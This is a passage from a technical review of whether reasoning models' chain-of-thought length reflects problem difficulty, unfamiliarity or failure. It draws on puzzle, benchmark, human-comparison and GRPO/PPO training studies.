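The paper's discussion gives slightly different accuracies for DeepSeek V3.2, 76.2% on trivial puzzles and 51.4% at the normal level, but the pattern is the same. Every model wrote more at each harder level, including the hardest, where it solved almost no puzzles.

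On hard puzzles, the top difficulty level, Kimi K2 wrote 40% more tokens than on normal ones, GPT-5 wrote 15% more and Qwen3 only 2% more. Qwen3's chains almost stopped getting longer with difficulty once its accuracy reached zero. These figures are averages, so length could still have fallen on some of the 21 kinds of puzzle, and even larger grids might have made it fall on all of them. But the results do show that chains don't always get shorter when a model fails.

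Chain length is an even less reliable guide to difficulty when comparing different models. Kimi K2 wrote more than GPT-5 on trivial puzzles and three times as much on hard ones, yet GPT-5 was more accurate at every level. A 20,000-token chain would suggest a hard puzzle if GPT-5 wrote it but an easy one if DeepSeek V3.2 did.

Berdoz and colleagues used language models to split the chains into separate claims and link each claim to those it followed from, which let them separate the claims that led to the solution from those that checked it afterwards. Among solved puzzles, longer chains had more checking relative to solving (r = 0.53), but their length was unrelated to a measure of how directly the reasoning led to the solution (r = −0.05). The links are imperfect, since a manual inspection found only 75.5% of 200 inferences fully correct. Even so, much of the extra length on a hard puzzle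 may be checking, which a reference measure such as A*'s operation count doesn't include.

As in the other studies, the harder puzzles may also be less familiar. Tatham's collection is public, and people are more likely to post worked solutions of small grids than of large ones. The averages are also harder to interpret because they combine solved and unsolved puzzles. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025) avoids this problem by plotting o3-mini's tokens against puzzle size for successful attempts only. But at large sizes only the easier puzzles and the luckier attempts remain, so the plot may understate how quickly length rises with puzzle size.

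### Larger problems that need no longer chain

Newer models can solve larger problems before they fail. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect even on the longer problems, while GPT-5 and o3 fell below 40% on the longest. The size at which accuracy collapses therefore depends on the model, and results for o3-mini or GPT-5 can't show where later models would fail. The study measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models' chains of thought get shorter when accuracy collapses.

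Tomlinson and colleagues did count tokens, and their choice of problems helps separate difficulty from input size. GPT-5.2's token count rose with input size on the three problems mentioned earlier, which need a longer chain as the input grows. It did not rise on problems that models can solve without any chain, such as finding the largest number in a list. Long inputs are probably about as unusual in training data for one kind of problem as for the other, so if unfamiliar length alone made a model write more, the chains should have grown on both kinds.

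Wrong answers also don't complicate this comparison for GPT-5.2, because it answered nearly every question correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 8,000 to 9,000 tokens to decide whether ones outnumber zeros in inputs of about 100 items, but its accuracy still fell to about 75% on the larger inputs. The problems are simple, and they test unfamiliarity only through input size. An unfamiliar kind of problem, or a familiar one in an unusual form, could change the length in other ways.

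## Ordinary and altered benchmark questions: difficulty, unfamiliarity or failure

In the maze and puzzle experiments, failure sometimes made chains longer and sometimes shorter. Benchmark questions from competitions and exams allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can have a model attempt the same question 16 or 20 times. If the failed attempts differ in length from the successful ones, the question's difficulty and familiarity can't explain the difference.

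### Opposite trends between and within questions

Harder questions can get longer chains on average even though, on each question, the longer attempts are more often wrong. This invented example has five attempts at each of two questions:

| Question | Correct attempts (tokens) | Wrong attempts (tokens) | Average length | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000; 1,200; 1,400; 1,600 | 2,800 | 1,600 | 80% |
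| Hard | 5,000; 6,000 | 7,000; 8,000; 9,000 | 7,000 | 40% |

Attempts at the hard question use more than four times as many tokens as attempts at the easy one. On both questions, every wrong attempt is longer than every correct one. But length alone doesn't show whether an attempt is correct, because the 2,800-token attempt at the easy question is wrong and the 5,000-token attempt at the hard question is right.

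Pooling all ten attempts exaggerates the link between length and error. Wrong attempts average 6,700 tokens and correct ones 2,700, a gap of 4,000, but the gap is 1,500 tokens on the easy question and 2,500 on the hard one. The pooled gap is larger because most of the wrong attempts come from the hard question, where even the correct chains are long. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) is one of several studies that analyse the two comparisons separately.

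### Longer chains on harder questions

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it*, gave four reasoning models 90 competition problems in mathematics and 198 multiple-choice science questions from a benchmark called GPQA-Diamond. Each model made 20 attempts at every question. The researchers then split the questions into three equal groups according to how often the model had solved them. For mathematics, the average chain lengths, in thousands of tokens, were:

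| Model | Easy: correct / wrong | Medium: correct / wrong | Hard: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 5.3 / 11.1 | 11.4 / 17.1 | 12.4 / 16.8 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 4.9 / 13.7 | 10.9 / 17.3 | 14.4 / 15.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.4 / none | 14.8 / 21.6 | 19.1 / 22.8 |
| R1-0528, a later R1 | 13.0 / none | 15.3 / 20.9 | 23.0 / 31.7 |

Correct attempts were between 1.8 and 2.9 times as long on the hard questions as on the easy ones. Failures can't explain this increase, though they could have raised the average across all attempts, because they tend to be long and are more common on hard questions.

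This is still empirical difficulty, so the hard group may include questions that were merely unfamiliar to the model. A chain may also be longer than the question requires. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls reasoning length a poor proxy for benchmark difficulty, because several models needed little or no explicit reasoning to solve many of the questions that got long chains.

### Longer attempts at the same question

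Wrong attempts are longer than correct ones throughout the table, but this doesn't quite compare attempts at the same question, because the correct attempts in each group come disproportionately from the easier questions. Hassid and colleagues also ran a stricter test, comparing the shortest and longest of the 20 chains for each question. On the mathematics problems, R1-0528 was right 83.3% of the time with its shortest chain, 78.2% with a random one and 58.9% with its longest. They left out attempts that never finished, so those don't account for the drop.

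The longest chain did worse than a random one in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, while the shortest did better than a random one in only 12. So an unusually long chain is a more reliable sign of failure than an unusually short one is of success. But there are many exceptions on individual questions. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that the longer response was more likely to be wrong in 72% of the AIME 2025 problems that drew both correct and wrong answers.

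The science questions don't fit the pattern as well. In the hardest third, correct chains were slightly longer than wrong ones for three of the four models and the same length for R1-0528. One possible reason is that each question has four options, so a model can guess the right letter even when its reasoning has failed. Some of the chains counted as correct may therefore contain failed reasoning.

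Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled statistically for differences between questions. Ten reasoning models made 16 attempts at each of 300 American competition problems and the same 198 science questions. The researchers subtracted each question's average length from the length of every attempt, did the same for correctness, and correlated the remaining differences in length and correctness. In the invented example, the 2,800-token attempt becomes +1,200 and the 5,000-token attempt becomes −2,000, which removes the difference in average length between the two questions.

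For most of the models, longer attempts were less accurate on both benchmarks. This pattern was most consistent on the three hardest of the six levels of competition problems. Results on easier problems were mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better with longer chains. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, length and accuracy were not significantly linked across all the science questions, but they were on the hard graduate-level ones.

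In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three small Qwen3 models and found that the length of an attempt mattered mainly on questions the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. Accuracy on these questions was highest near the average length of the correct attempts and fell as attempts got shorter or longer than that. Length made little difference on questions the model almost always or almost never solved.

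The method accounts for some of this. A question that a model solves 95% of the time has few failures for length to predict. The peak is also partly artificial, because the researchers expressed each length in standard deviations from the mean of the correct attempts. With four correct attempts, none can be two standard deviations from their mean, but a wrong attempt can be any distance from it. Accuracy would therefore appear lower at extreme lengths even if correct and wrong attempts had the same spread. The bias shrinks as the number of correct attempts grows.

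### Do long chains mean the same thing in every model?

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four models three attempts at each of 150 problems from MATH500 and sorted each model's 450 attempts into ten equal groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 80.0% in the shortest group, peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth, and fell to 44.4% in the longest. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell less, from a peak of 93.3% to 73.3%. Zhai and colleagues call the curve for Qwen3-30B-Thinking essentially flat, although its accuracy fell from 100% in the second group to 68.9% in the ninth before recovering to 84.4%.

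They conclude that an unusually long chain from R1 means the model is having difficulty, while QwQ and Qwen3 habitually write long chains. Two features of the design weaken this contrast, though it may be right. The groups pool different problems, so the group with the longest chains probably contains more of the hard ones. Truncation may also have affected the models unequally. The researchers report a cap of 8,192 tokens, and R1's longest group averaged 4,525 words, which in mathematical text could come close to that cap, so some of those attempts may have run out of tokens before giving an answer. Qwen3's longest group averaged 8,898 words, which can't fit into 8,192 tokens, so the cap evidently didn't limit its chains in the same way.

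### Long chains as a symptom

A longer attempt at the same question may be more likely to fail because more steps give a model more chances to make an error. Alternatively, a model that has already gone wrong may keep writing because nothing it tries works.

Feng and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each chain into a graph of steps and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The share of abandoned steps predicted wrong answers in all ten models on both benchmarks, more consistently than length did. Editing abandoned attempts out of unsuccessful chains substantially raised accuracy, which suggests that these attempts also help cause wrong answers. Length would then be a rough proxy for the number of abandoned attempts.

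The pattern doesn't depend on reasoning training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measures how well length separates correct from wrong answers using AUROC, which here is the chance that a random correct answer is shorter than a random wrong one. The AUROC reached 0.965 on one benchmark, where random guessing would give 0.5. The study's strongest result came from a model without reasoning training. On open-ended mathematics, turning the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on or off did not change how informative length was. But an AUROC for a whole benchmark also compares attempts at different questions, so, like the pooled averages in the invented example, it can overstate how informative length is about repeated attempts at one question.

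Correct and wrong chains also overlap a lot in length, which is not visible in pooled figures. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong chain was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark, but the overlap was too large to judge a single answer by its length. Outside mathematics, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that R1's errors on one set of questions about other people's mental states clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. The separation between correct and wrong answers was weaker on another set.

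### Copying the length of human solutions

Language models may have learned from their training text to write more on harder questions. Yue, Madaan and colleagues (2024) suggest this in *HARP*, a set of 5,409 problems from American mathematics competitions that Feng and colleagues later drew on. They tested ten models on the 4,780 problems with short answers. All ten wrote more on harder problems, including eight with no special reasoning training. The solutions that people had posted online for the same problems also got longer with difficulty. A model could learn from such data that a certain style of problem usually precedes a long solution, without estimating how much work the problem needs.

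The larger of the two Llama models in the study became slightly more accurate over the three hardest levels, rising from 34.1% to 38.1%, while most other models' accuracy fell steeply. Both Llama models often switched to the right answer without justification, which led Yue and colleagues to suspect that the problems were in the training data. If so, the models wrote long solutions to problems whose answers they already knew, as copying would predict. But the Llama prompt, unlike the other models' prompts, included an instruction to solve simple problems concisely and complex ones step by step, so the trend in length may have come from that instruction.

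Harder problems in this collection tend to have longer human solutions, so the overall trend fits two explanations equally well: models may copy the length of human solutions, or they may need more computation for harder problems. Hard problems with short human solutions would distinguish these explanations. The collection has about two human solutions per problem, so researchers could check whether, among problems of the same level, models write more on those with longer human solutions.

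Copying human solutions can't explain the within-problem results, since those solutions are the same for every attempt at a question. It also doesn't fully explain the behavior of reasoning models, whose chains are far longer than posted solutions, which usually give the finished argument without the search. Imitation might still determine which problems initially get longer chains, with reinforcement learning then stretching those lengths.

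If models copy, chain length should depend on how a question looks. Removing one fact from a question barely changes its appearance but can make it unanswerable.

### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made such questions by removing one number from each of 582 grade-school word problems in GSM8K and one necessary condition from each of 58 MATH500 problems. They then checked by hand that the results were unsolvable. For example, a question about how far someone runs in a week has no answer if it omits the length of each run. The table gives average response lengths in tokens, including the final answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are not reasoning models.

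| Model | GSM8K, complete | GSM8K, premise missing | MATH500, complete | MATH500, premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 472 | 487 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 502 | 568 |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 2,502 | 4,189 |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 1,553 | 3,772 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 3,200 | 7,268 |

The reasoning models in the table wrote 1.7 to 3.9 times as much when the premise was missing. This is evidence against simple copying, and against the hypothesis, suggested by the small-model experiments, that a reasoning model writes about as much on a new problem as on similar-looking ones. The compute law makes no clear prediction here, because its κ is the length of the shortest valid solution and these questions have no valid solution unless "this can't be answered" counts as one.

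In 95.5% of its chains on the altered GSM8K questions, R1 expressed doubt that the question was solvable, on average at about the second step, so the extra length doesn't seem to reflect difficulty in spotting the gap. Yet R1 declined to answer only 16.5% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined 46.9% with a sixteenth of the tokens. R1's use of "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" rose from about 4 to 45 per response, and Fan and colleagues describe chains that return to the question and contain guesses about what the user meant.

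The extra length also appears when most final responses are correct. In another set, Fan and colleagues attached the question from one elementary-school problem to the story from another, so that a question about pencils might follow a story about cookies. The o3-mini model correctly declined to answer 93.0% of these, and R1 84.3%. They still averaged 1,299 and 1,996 tokens, respectively, more than they wrote on complete GSM8K questions, which are harder than the problems used to build this set.

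Unfamiliarity is a natural explanation for the long chains on unanswerable questions. Such questions were probably rare in training, because reinforcement learning of the kind used for R1-Zero needs questions with checkable answers. But the same training could also produce long chains if it teaches a model to stop only once it has an answer that passes its checks. The model would then keep going on a question that has no answer.

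A 2026 follow-up helps to separate these explanations. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, tested two reasoning models on Fan and colleagues' questions and on other benchmarks, including one in medical diagnosis. They tried an instruction to check first whether the question contained all the necessary information, to say so if it didn't, and otherwise to answer in as few tokens as possible. They also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for declining unanswerable questions, with no reward for brevity. Average response lengths in tokens were:

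| Model and condition | Insufficient information | Complete questions |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 14B, unchanged | 2,606 | 1,687 |
| with the instruction | 715 | 1,047 |
| after reinforcement learning | 1,765 | 1,770 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, unchanged | 2,839 | 2,659 |
| with the instruction | 960 | 1,440 |
| after reinforcement learning | 1,200 | 1,694 |

The two columns contain different mixes of questions, so the changes down each column are more informative than the gap between columns in any one row. The instruction shortened responses to complete questions by 38% and 46%, but to unanswerable ones by 73% and 66%. It didn't change the models' training, so the questions were as unfamiliar as before. Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't force a long chain, and much of the excess length seems to come from models not treating "there isn't enough information" as an acceptable final answer.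 The request for brevity may also have shortened responses to unanswerable questions, though it explicitly applied only to answerable ones.

The reinforcement learning results are harder to attribute to a single cause, because training both made unanswerable questions familiar and rewarded the model for declining them. Training also shortened responses to difficult questions that do have answers. Qwen3's average response to a set of olympiad-level problems fell from 44,000 to 34,800 tokens, while the share it solved at least once in eight attempts stayed at about 87%. About a fifth of the original length therefore seems to have been unnecessary.

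A model can also learn this behavior from very few examples. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't a reasoning model, on 50 of R1's responses to requests to evaluate formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). Its responses to GSM8K questions then became much longer, and were even longer when a premise was missing. Before fine-tuning, its responses weren't longer for questions with missing premises.

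### Guessing at the training data

For most of these models, nobody outside the developer can tell how far a test question is from the training data. Yue and colleagues could not check their suspicion about Llama because they had no access to its training text. Unanswerable questions are probably rare in reasoning models' training data, but this is also a guess.

Release dates partly solve this problem. DeepSeek released R1-Distill 32B in January 2025, before the AIME 2025 competition, so the model can't have trained on its problems. In Hassid and colleagues' tests, it averaged 11,558 tokens on them and solved 56.4%, compared with 9,614 tokens and 71.8% on AIME 2024. Unfamiliar problems or a harder competition could explain the difference. The other three models also wrote 8% to 11% more on the 2025 problems, although all three came out after the competition. A new AIME paper is still in-distribution,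 so it can't show how length changes under a distribution shift.

Researchers could test this directly on models with published training data, such as the two Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI that Althoubi's experiments included. They could search the data for problems that closely resemble each benchmark question, then compare chain lengths on questions that the model solves equally often but that have different numbers of similar problems in the data.

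## Comparison with human response times

Benchmark studies usually measure difficulty by how often the model fails, so the difficulty measure and the chain length both come from the same model. Human response times on the same problems measure difficulty independently of the model. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared these times with chain length on seven tasks, first for DeepSeek-R1 and then for five other open reasoning models. Two later papers reused the data and give the size of each task. The figures for visual puzzles are from *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026), and the rest are from *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026).

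| Task | What the solver does | Problems | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | Calculates | 84 | 60 people, both formats |
| Arithmetic in words | Calculates | 84 | As above |
| Syllogisms | Solves short deductive problems | 32 | 24 people |
| Logical consistency | Judges whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 people |
| Relational reasoning | Combines comparisons, as in "A is taller than B" | 84 | 310 people |
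| Intuitive reasoning | Judges causes in short stories | 144 | 58 people |
| Visual puzzles (ARC) | Infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

De Varda and colleagues compared people's response time on each problem with the number of tokens in the model's chain of thought. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they counted tokens because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the problem. They calculated within-task correlations across problems of one kind, such as syllogisms, and a cross-task correlation from the averages for whole tasks.

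For R1, the correlation (Pearson's r) between chain length and human response time averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across them. The within-task average means that chain length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in people's times. Some tasks were well below that average, including syllogisms (0.43) and relational reasoning (0.27). The cross-task correlation is much higher partly because it compares task averages. With only seven data points, two of them arithmetic, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.81 to just under 1.

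### The case for a shared cost

Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models for correct answers, not for resembling people. If models still write most on the problems that take people longest, a natural explanation is that those problems require more work from any solver. Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research, told MIT News that the convergence was "really quite striking" because nobody had designed the models to do this. The argument is weaker for R1, because its training also included imitation.

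De Varda and Fedorenko's claim is narrower than their paper's title suggests. They leave open whether models represent information as the brain does. They also doubt that the words of the chain are the computation, because a chain can contain errors and nonsense and still end in the right answer. They see length as a sign of computation that happens elsewhere in the network. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which compares people and models on content moderation dilemmas, also does not claim that the two reach decisions through similar internal processes.

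### Reading time

People's response times include reading time, and a longer problem may also give a model more to restate. Response times and chain-of-thought length could therefore correlate because of problem length alone. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, checked this with 160 new comparisons, in which the solver reads the beginning and end of a short story and picks the better of two explanations for what happened in between. About 30 people answered each problem, and their response times had a correlation of 0.67 with problem length.

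Arthur then calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of each quantity that problem length predicts. They ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models, with R1 at 0.33, so reading time doesn't explain the whole match. But DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step. The gap between V3 and R1 could be chance (p = 0.22), so we can't conclude from these data that R1's extra training produced the match.

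Arthur's main results used one chain per problem. Averaging 25 chains, sampled at the developer's recommended randomness setting, raised the partial correlation from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. The length of a single chain is evidently a noisy measurement, even on problems where the average length follows human response time.

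### Arithmetic and learned verbosity

*PNAS*, which published the original study, printed three critical letters in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, ran GPT-OSS-120B on six of the tasks under five conditions, including one with no chain of thought. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. People took longer on two-digit sums than on one-digit sums, but the model wrote about the same number of tokens for both. Vankov and colleagues attribute the correlation to models copying the longer demonstrations that came with harder problems in training.

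Chain length could still rise with difficulty on these problems, despite the accuracy result. A model that can add small numbers without a chain will be right whatever it writes, and Wang left arithmetic out of the later analysis because all the reasoning models were at ceiling on it. The result does make "cost" a doubtful name for chain length, because the model didn't need the chain to get the answer.

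Yueqing Hu, who later ran the effort study with Wang, wrote another of the letters. According to Hu and Wang's summary, Hu argued that the tokens may help the model produce later text without recording the underlying computation. De Varda and colleagues answered that a chain can predict human effort without being a faithful record, just as people's spoken accounts of their own thinking are informative but incomplete. In the third letter, Marin Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike but work differently, as a bird and a car do. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match concerns how much effort each problem requires and does not imply a shared algorithm.

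Hu and Wang tested the arithmetic objection more thoroughly, following de Varda and colleagues' reply to Vankov. They compared subtraction with addition, sums that need carrying with sums that don't, three numbers with two, and two-digit numbers with one-digit numbers. Across two GPT-OSS models, two formats and three effort settings, the models wrote longer chains for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons.

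The count overstates the evidence, since arithmetic chains were nearly the same length at every effort setting, so the 48 comparisons are closer to 16 independent ones. The exception was the contrast that Vankov and colleagues chose, one digit versus two. For problems written in words, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort showed essentially no difference in chain length. GPT-OSS-120B wrote more for two digits in the same condition, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045). The two sets of results are compatible if extra digits lengthen chains slightly, but too little to see in the 12 problems that Vankov and colleagues plotted.

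Carrying is a better test because it adds a step without adding digits. People were significantly slower when they had to carry in sums written in digits (p = 0.007) but not in sums written in words (p = 0.26). GPT-OSS-120B also wrote significantly more when sums in digits required carrying, but the smaller model didn't. Hu and Wang see this as evidence against a general habit of verbosity. The result does rule out a model that writes the same amount for every sum, but the model could still be copying written demonstrations, which are usually also longer for sums with carrying.

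### Changing the effort setting

GPT-OSS models can be set to low, medium or high reasoning effort. Hu and Wang found that the match with people stayed the same across the three settings; they had also considered that it might improve as effort rises or peak at medium. The within-task correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and their average was between 0.51 and 0.52 at each setting. The cross-task correlation was about 0.89 at all three.

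They conclude that training determines how a model distributes tokens across problems, and that the effort setting only caps the total. They compare this to a practised skill, which changes little when someone has more time. They also cite earlier evidence that the match weakens in models trained to imitate another model's chains, which suggests that the match depends on the kind of training.

The main difficulty is that the effort setting barely changed the length of the chains. On arithmetic, chains averaged about the same length at high and low effort. Hu and Wang write in their methods that if this happened, the manipulation would have failed and an unchanged correlation would be uninformative. They then treat the failure as a finding about the models. They also class their statistical result as inconclusive, because the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if effort has no effect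 as if it has one. The setting can still matter, since Arthur found that higher effort improved accuracy on the hardest third of the story problems.

Even if the setting had changed the length of the chains, the correlation might have stayed the same. Hu and Wang correlated the logarithms of tokens and times, and doubling every chain adds the same constant to every token logarithm, which does not change r. A stable correlation also would not show whether a model works through the steps or recognises a type of problem and writes the usual amount, since a model could do either whatever the setting.

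### Successful and failed attempts

People and models can take longest on the same problems but differ in whether their longer attempts tend to succeed. Wang (not Hu's co-author) examined these two questions separately in data from the *PNAS* study. For five reasoning models, chain length on the visual puzzles had a Spearman correlation of 0.16 to 0.30 with human response time. Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, and the table converts the results into percentages. For example, successful human attempts at a visual puzzle typically took 27% longer than failed ones.

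| Task | People's successful attempts, compared with failed ones | Models' successful attempts, compared with failed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning | About 10% longer (p = 0.087) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On the visual puzzles, people who took longer were more often right, while longer chains were more often wrong. The results on the intuitive task point in the same direction, though the difference among people could be due to chance. On relational reasoning, however, correct answers were associated with longer response times in people and longer chains in models.

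The relational result depends on the method of analysis. When Wang analysed people and models together on 58 shared problems, the models' successful chains came out about 39% shorter than their failed ones. This joint analysis assumes that a problem that lengthens human times by some percentage lengthens chains by the same percentage. If difficulty lengthens chains proportionally more than human times, the analysis counts some of the extra length as an effect of failure. That may have happened here, because on the visual puzzles chain length varied more than twice as steeply with a problem's success rate as human time did. The separate analyses in the table are safer to rely on because they avoid this assumption. But each model made only five to eight errors on the relational problems, too few to be confident in either result.

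The table does not show repeated attempts by the same person or model. The human data have no participant identifiers, so the human figures compare different people, and more careful people may have been both slower and more accurate. Each model made one attempt per problem, so the model figures largely compare different models. The benchmark studies that sampled one model repeatedly are better evidence that long attempts tend to fail.

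Wang attributes the human pattern to some people giving up early. Among failed attempts at visual puzzles, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the answer grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Controlling for the number of edits roughly halved the link between time and success. Part of the remaining link may reflect time spent drawing the answer, which people's times include but the models' chain lengths exclude. Compared with successful chains of similar length, failed chains had more words such as "wait" and "actually" on the visual puzzles and more repeated phrases on the relational ones.

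### What people and models both find familiar

Human response time doesn't depend on the model, but it isn't a count of the steps a problem requires. People answer familiar problems faster, and problems that people meet often also tend to appear often in the text that models learn from. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* cites research in which the content of logic problems influenced both people and language models, which suggests that both are sensitive to familiarity. A match between response times and token counts could therefore reflect shared familiarity as well as a shared need for computation.

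People's experience and a language model's probably differ most on the visual puzzles, since people can look at the grids. The correlations on these puzzles were low, but the four models with the most scored answers also got 80% to 95% of those answers wrong. The correlations may therefore have been low because the models failed to solve the puzzles, as on the unfamiliar mazes.

None of these studies tests a known distribution shift, because none establishes what its models had trained on. Arthur chose story problems partly because their form doesn't indicate how hard they are, which removes one shortcut, but the problems come from a dataset that had been public since 2020. Arthur argues that a model that had memorised them would have solved nearly all of them, whereas the models tended to fail where people did. Arthur concedes that the models may still have seen the problems in training.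 The maze experiments had a known shift but no human response times. Their open grids would make a sharp comparison, because a person can see a route across one at a glance, while the model trained on Wilson mazes often wrote until it reached its token limit.

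## Training changes that create or remove the correlation

The studies of reasoning models described so far mostly compare chain-of-thought lengths in finished models. If length tracks difficulty in such a model, the cause could be the work the problems need or the way developers trained the model. Researchers can separate the two by changing one part of the training and measuring how length changes. They have focused most on a division by length in the formula DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero.

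### Long wrong answers in GRPO

The formula belongs to a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes G attempts at each question, and training adjusts the network to increase

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[wᵢₜAᵢ, clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ], with Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R).

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt i, and Rᵢ is its reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ratio wᵢₜ is the new probability of the attempt's t-th token divided by the old one, and the clip function stops a single update from changing that probability too much. Aᵢ, the advantage, is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so each token counts in proportion to Aᵢ/|oᵢ|.

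In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that dividing by |oᵢ|, the answer's length in tokens, reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. If the model gets 4 of 16 attempts right, the advantage is about 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Each token then gets a penalty of 0.00058 in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.000058 in one of 10,000 tokens. For right answers, each token gets a larger boost when the answer is short. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO trains a model to give shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

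The two pressures partly offset each other. In the example, the advantages of the four right answers total 6.93 and those of the twelve wrong ones total −6.93. These totals always cancel. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the length bias in GRPO as minor for this reason, though larger in a related method called GSPO. But the cancellation is complete only if the model can't tell a failing attempt from a successful one. If failing attempts contain recognisable signs, such as repeated changes of approach, a model can learn to keep writing after those signs and to stop early without them.

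We can infer from this that the length term alone could make a model write more on harder problems, though no experiment here tests it directly. If training left right answers averaging 2,000 tokens and wrong ones 6,000 on every question, a question that the model solves 90% of the time would get 2,400 tokens on average, and one that it solves 10% of the time would get 5,600. Length would correlate with empirical difficulty even if both questions needed the same amount of work.

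This mechanism has two limits. When all the attempts at a question are wrong, every advantage is zero, so GRPO learns nothing from questions the model never solves. The length term also favours short correct answers on every question, so something else must produce the correlation among correct attempts, which Hassid and colleagues found were about two to three times as long on hard questions as on easy ones.

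### Training without the length term

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a corrected version that doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. Responses got longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer even as the reward improved more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five test benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were also much shorter than the GRPO model's. The divisions therefore account for only some of the growth in length. The comparison pools all the questions, so it doesn't show whether the link between length and difficulty weakened.

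The problem also occurs outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, and found that all five divided by response length, even though PPO's formula does not.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth to the broader assumption that every token of an attempt deserves equal credit for the result. Kambhampati, a co-author, made the same argument in *Position*. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four numbers to reach a target, and compared GRPO with two simpler methods. One fine-tuned the model only on its own correct answers, and the other also made its wrong answers less probable.

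With GRPO and with the method that used both right and wrong answers, wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer, while right answers lengthened only slightly. When training used only right answers, right answers stayed about the same length, and wrong answers were about as long. Learning from wrong answers therefore seems to drive the growth. Giving every token of an attempt equal credit may not be the cause, because Dr. GRPO does this too and still produces shorter wrong answers. The extra length may still have helped, since the model trained only on right answers solved 53.6% of the Countdown test problems, compared with 71.4% for GRPO.

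In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on four olympiad problems, chosen because the model had failed them in every one of many attempts. Every attempt during training got a reward of −0.5, but the responses still grew longer, and the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, fell as they did. Under the usual PPO settings, the average loss on a wrong answer is roughly inversely proportional to its length, so a response ten times as long has about a tenth of the loss. The experiment covers only one model and four problems, but it shows that training can make responses to hard problems longer without the extra length solving any of them.

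Fatemi and colleagues reject the explanation that Liu and colleagues give for GRPO, because a longer response has a larger divisor but also more penalised tokens. They instead attribute longer responses to the effect of training on the token that ends a response. When an answer is wrong, training makes that token less probable, so the model is more likely to continue next time. This would also happen without the division by length, which may be why responses still grew under Dr. GRPO. But training on right answers makes stopping more probable, so the net effect again depends on whether the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

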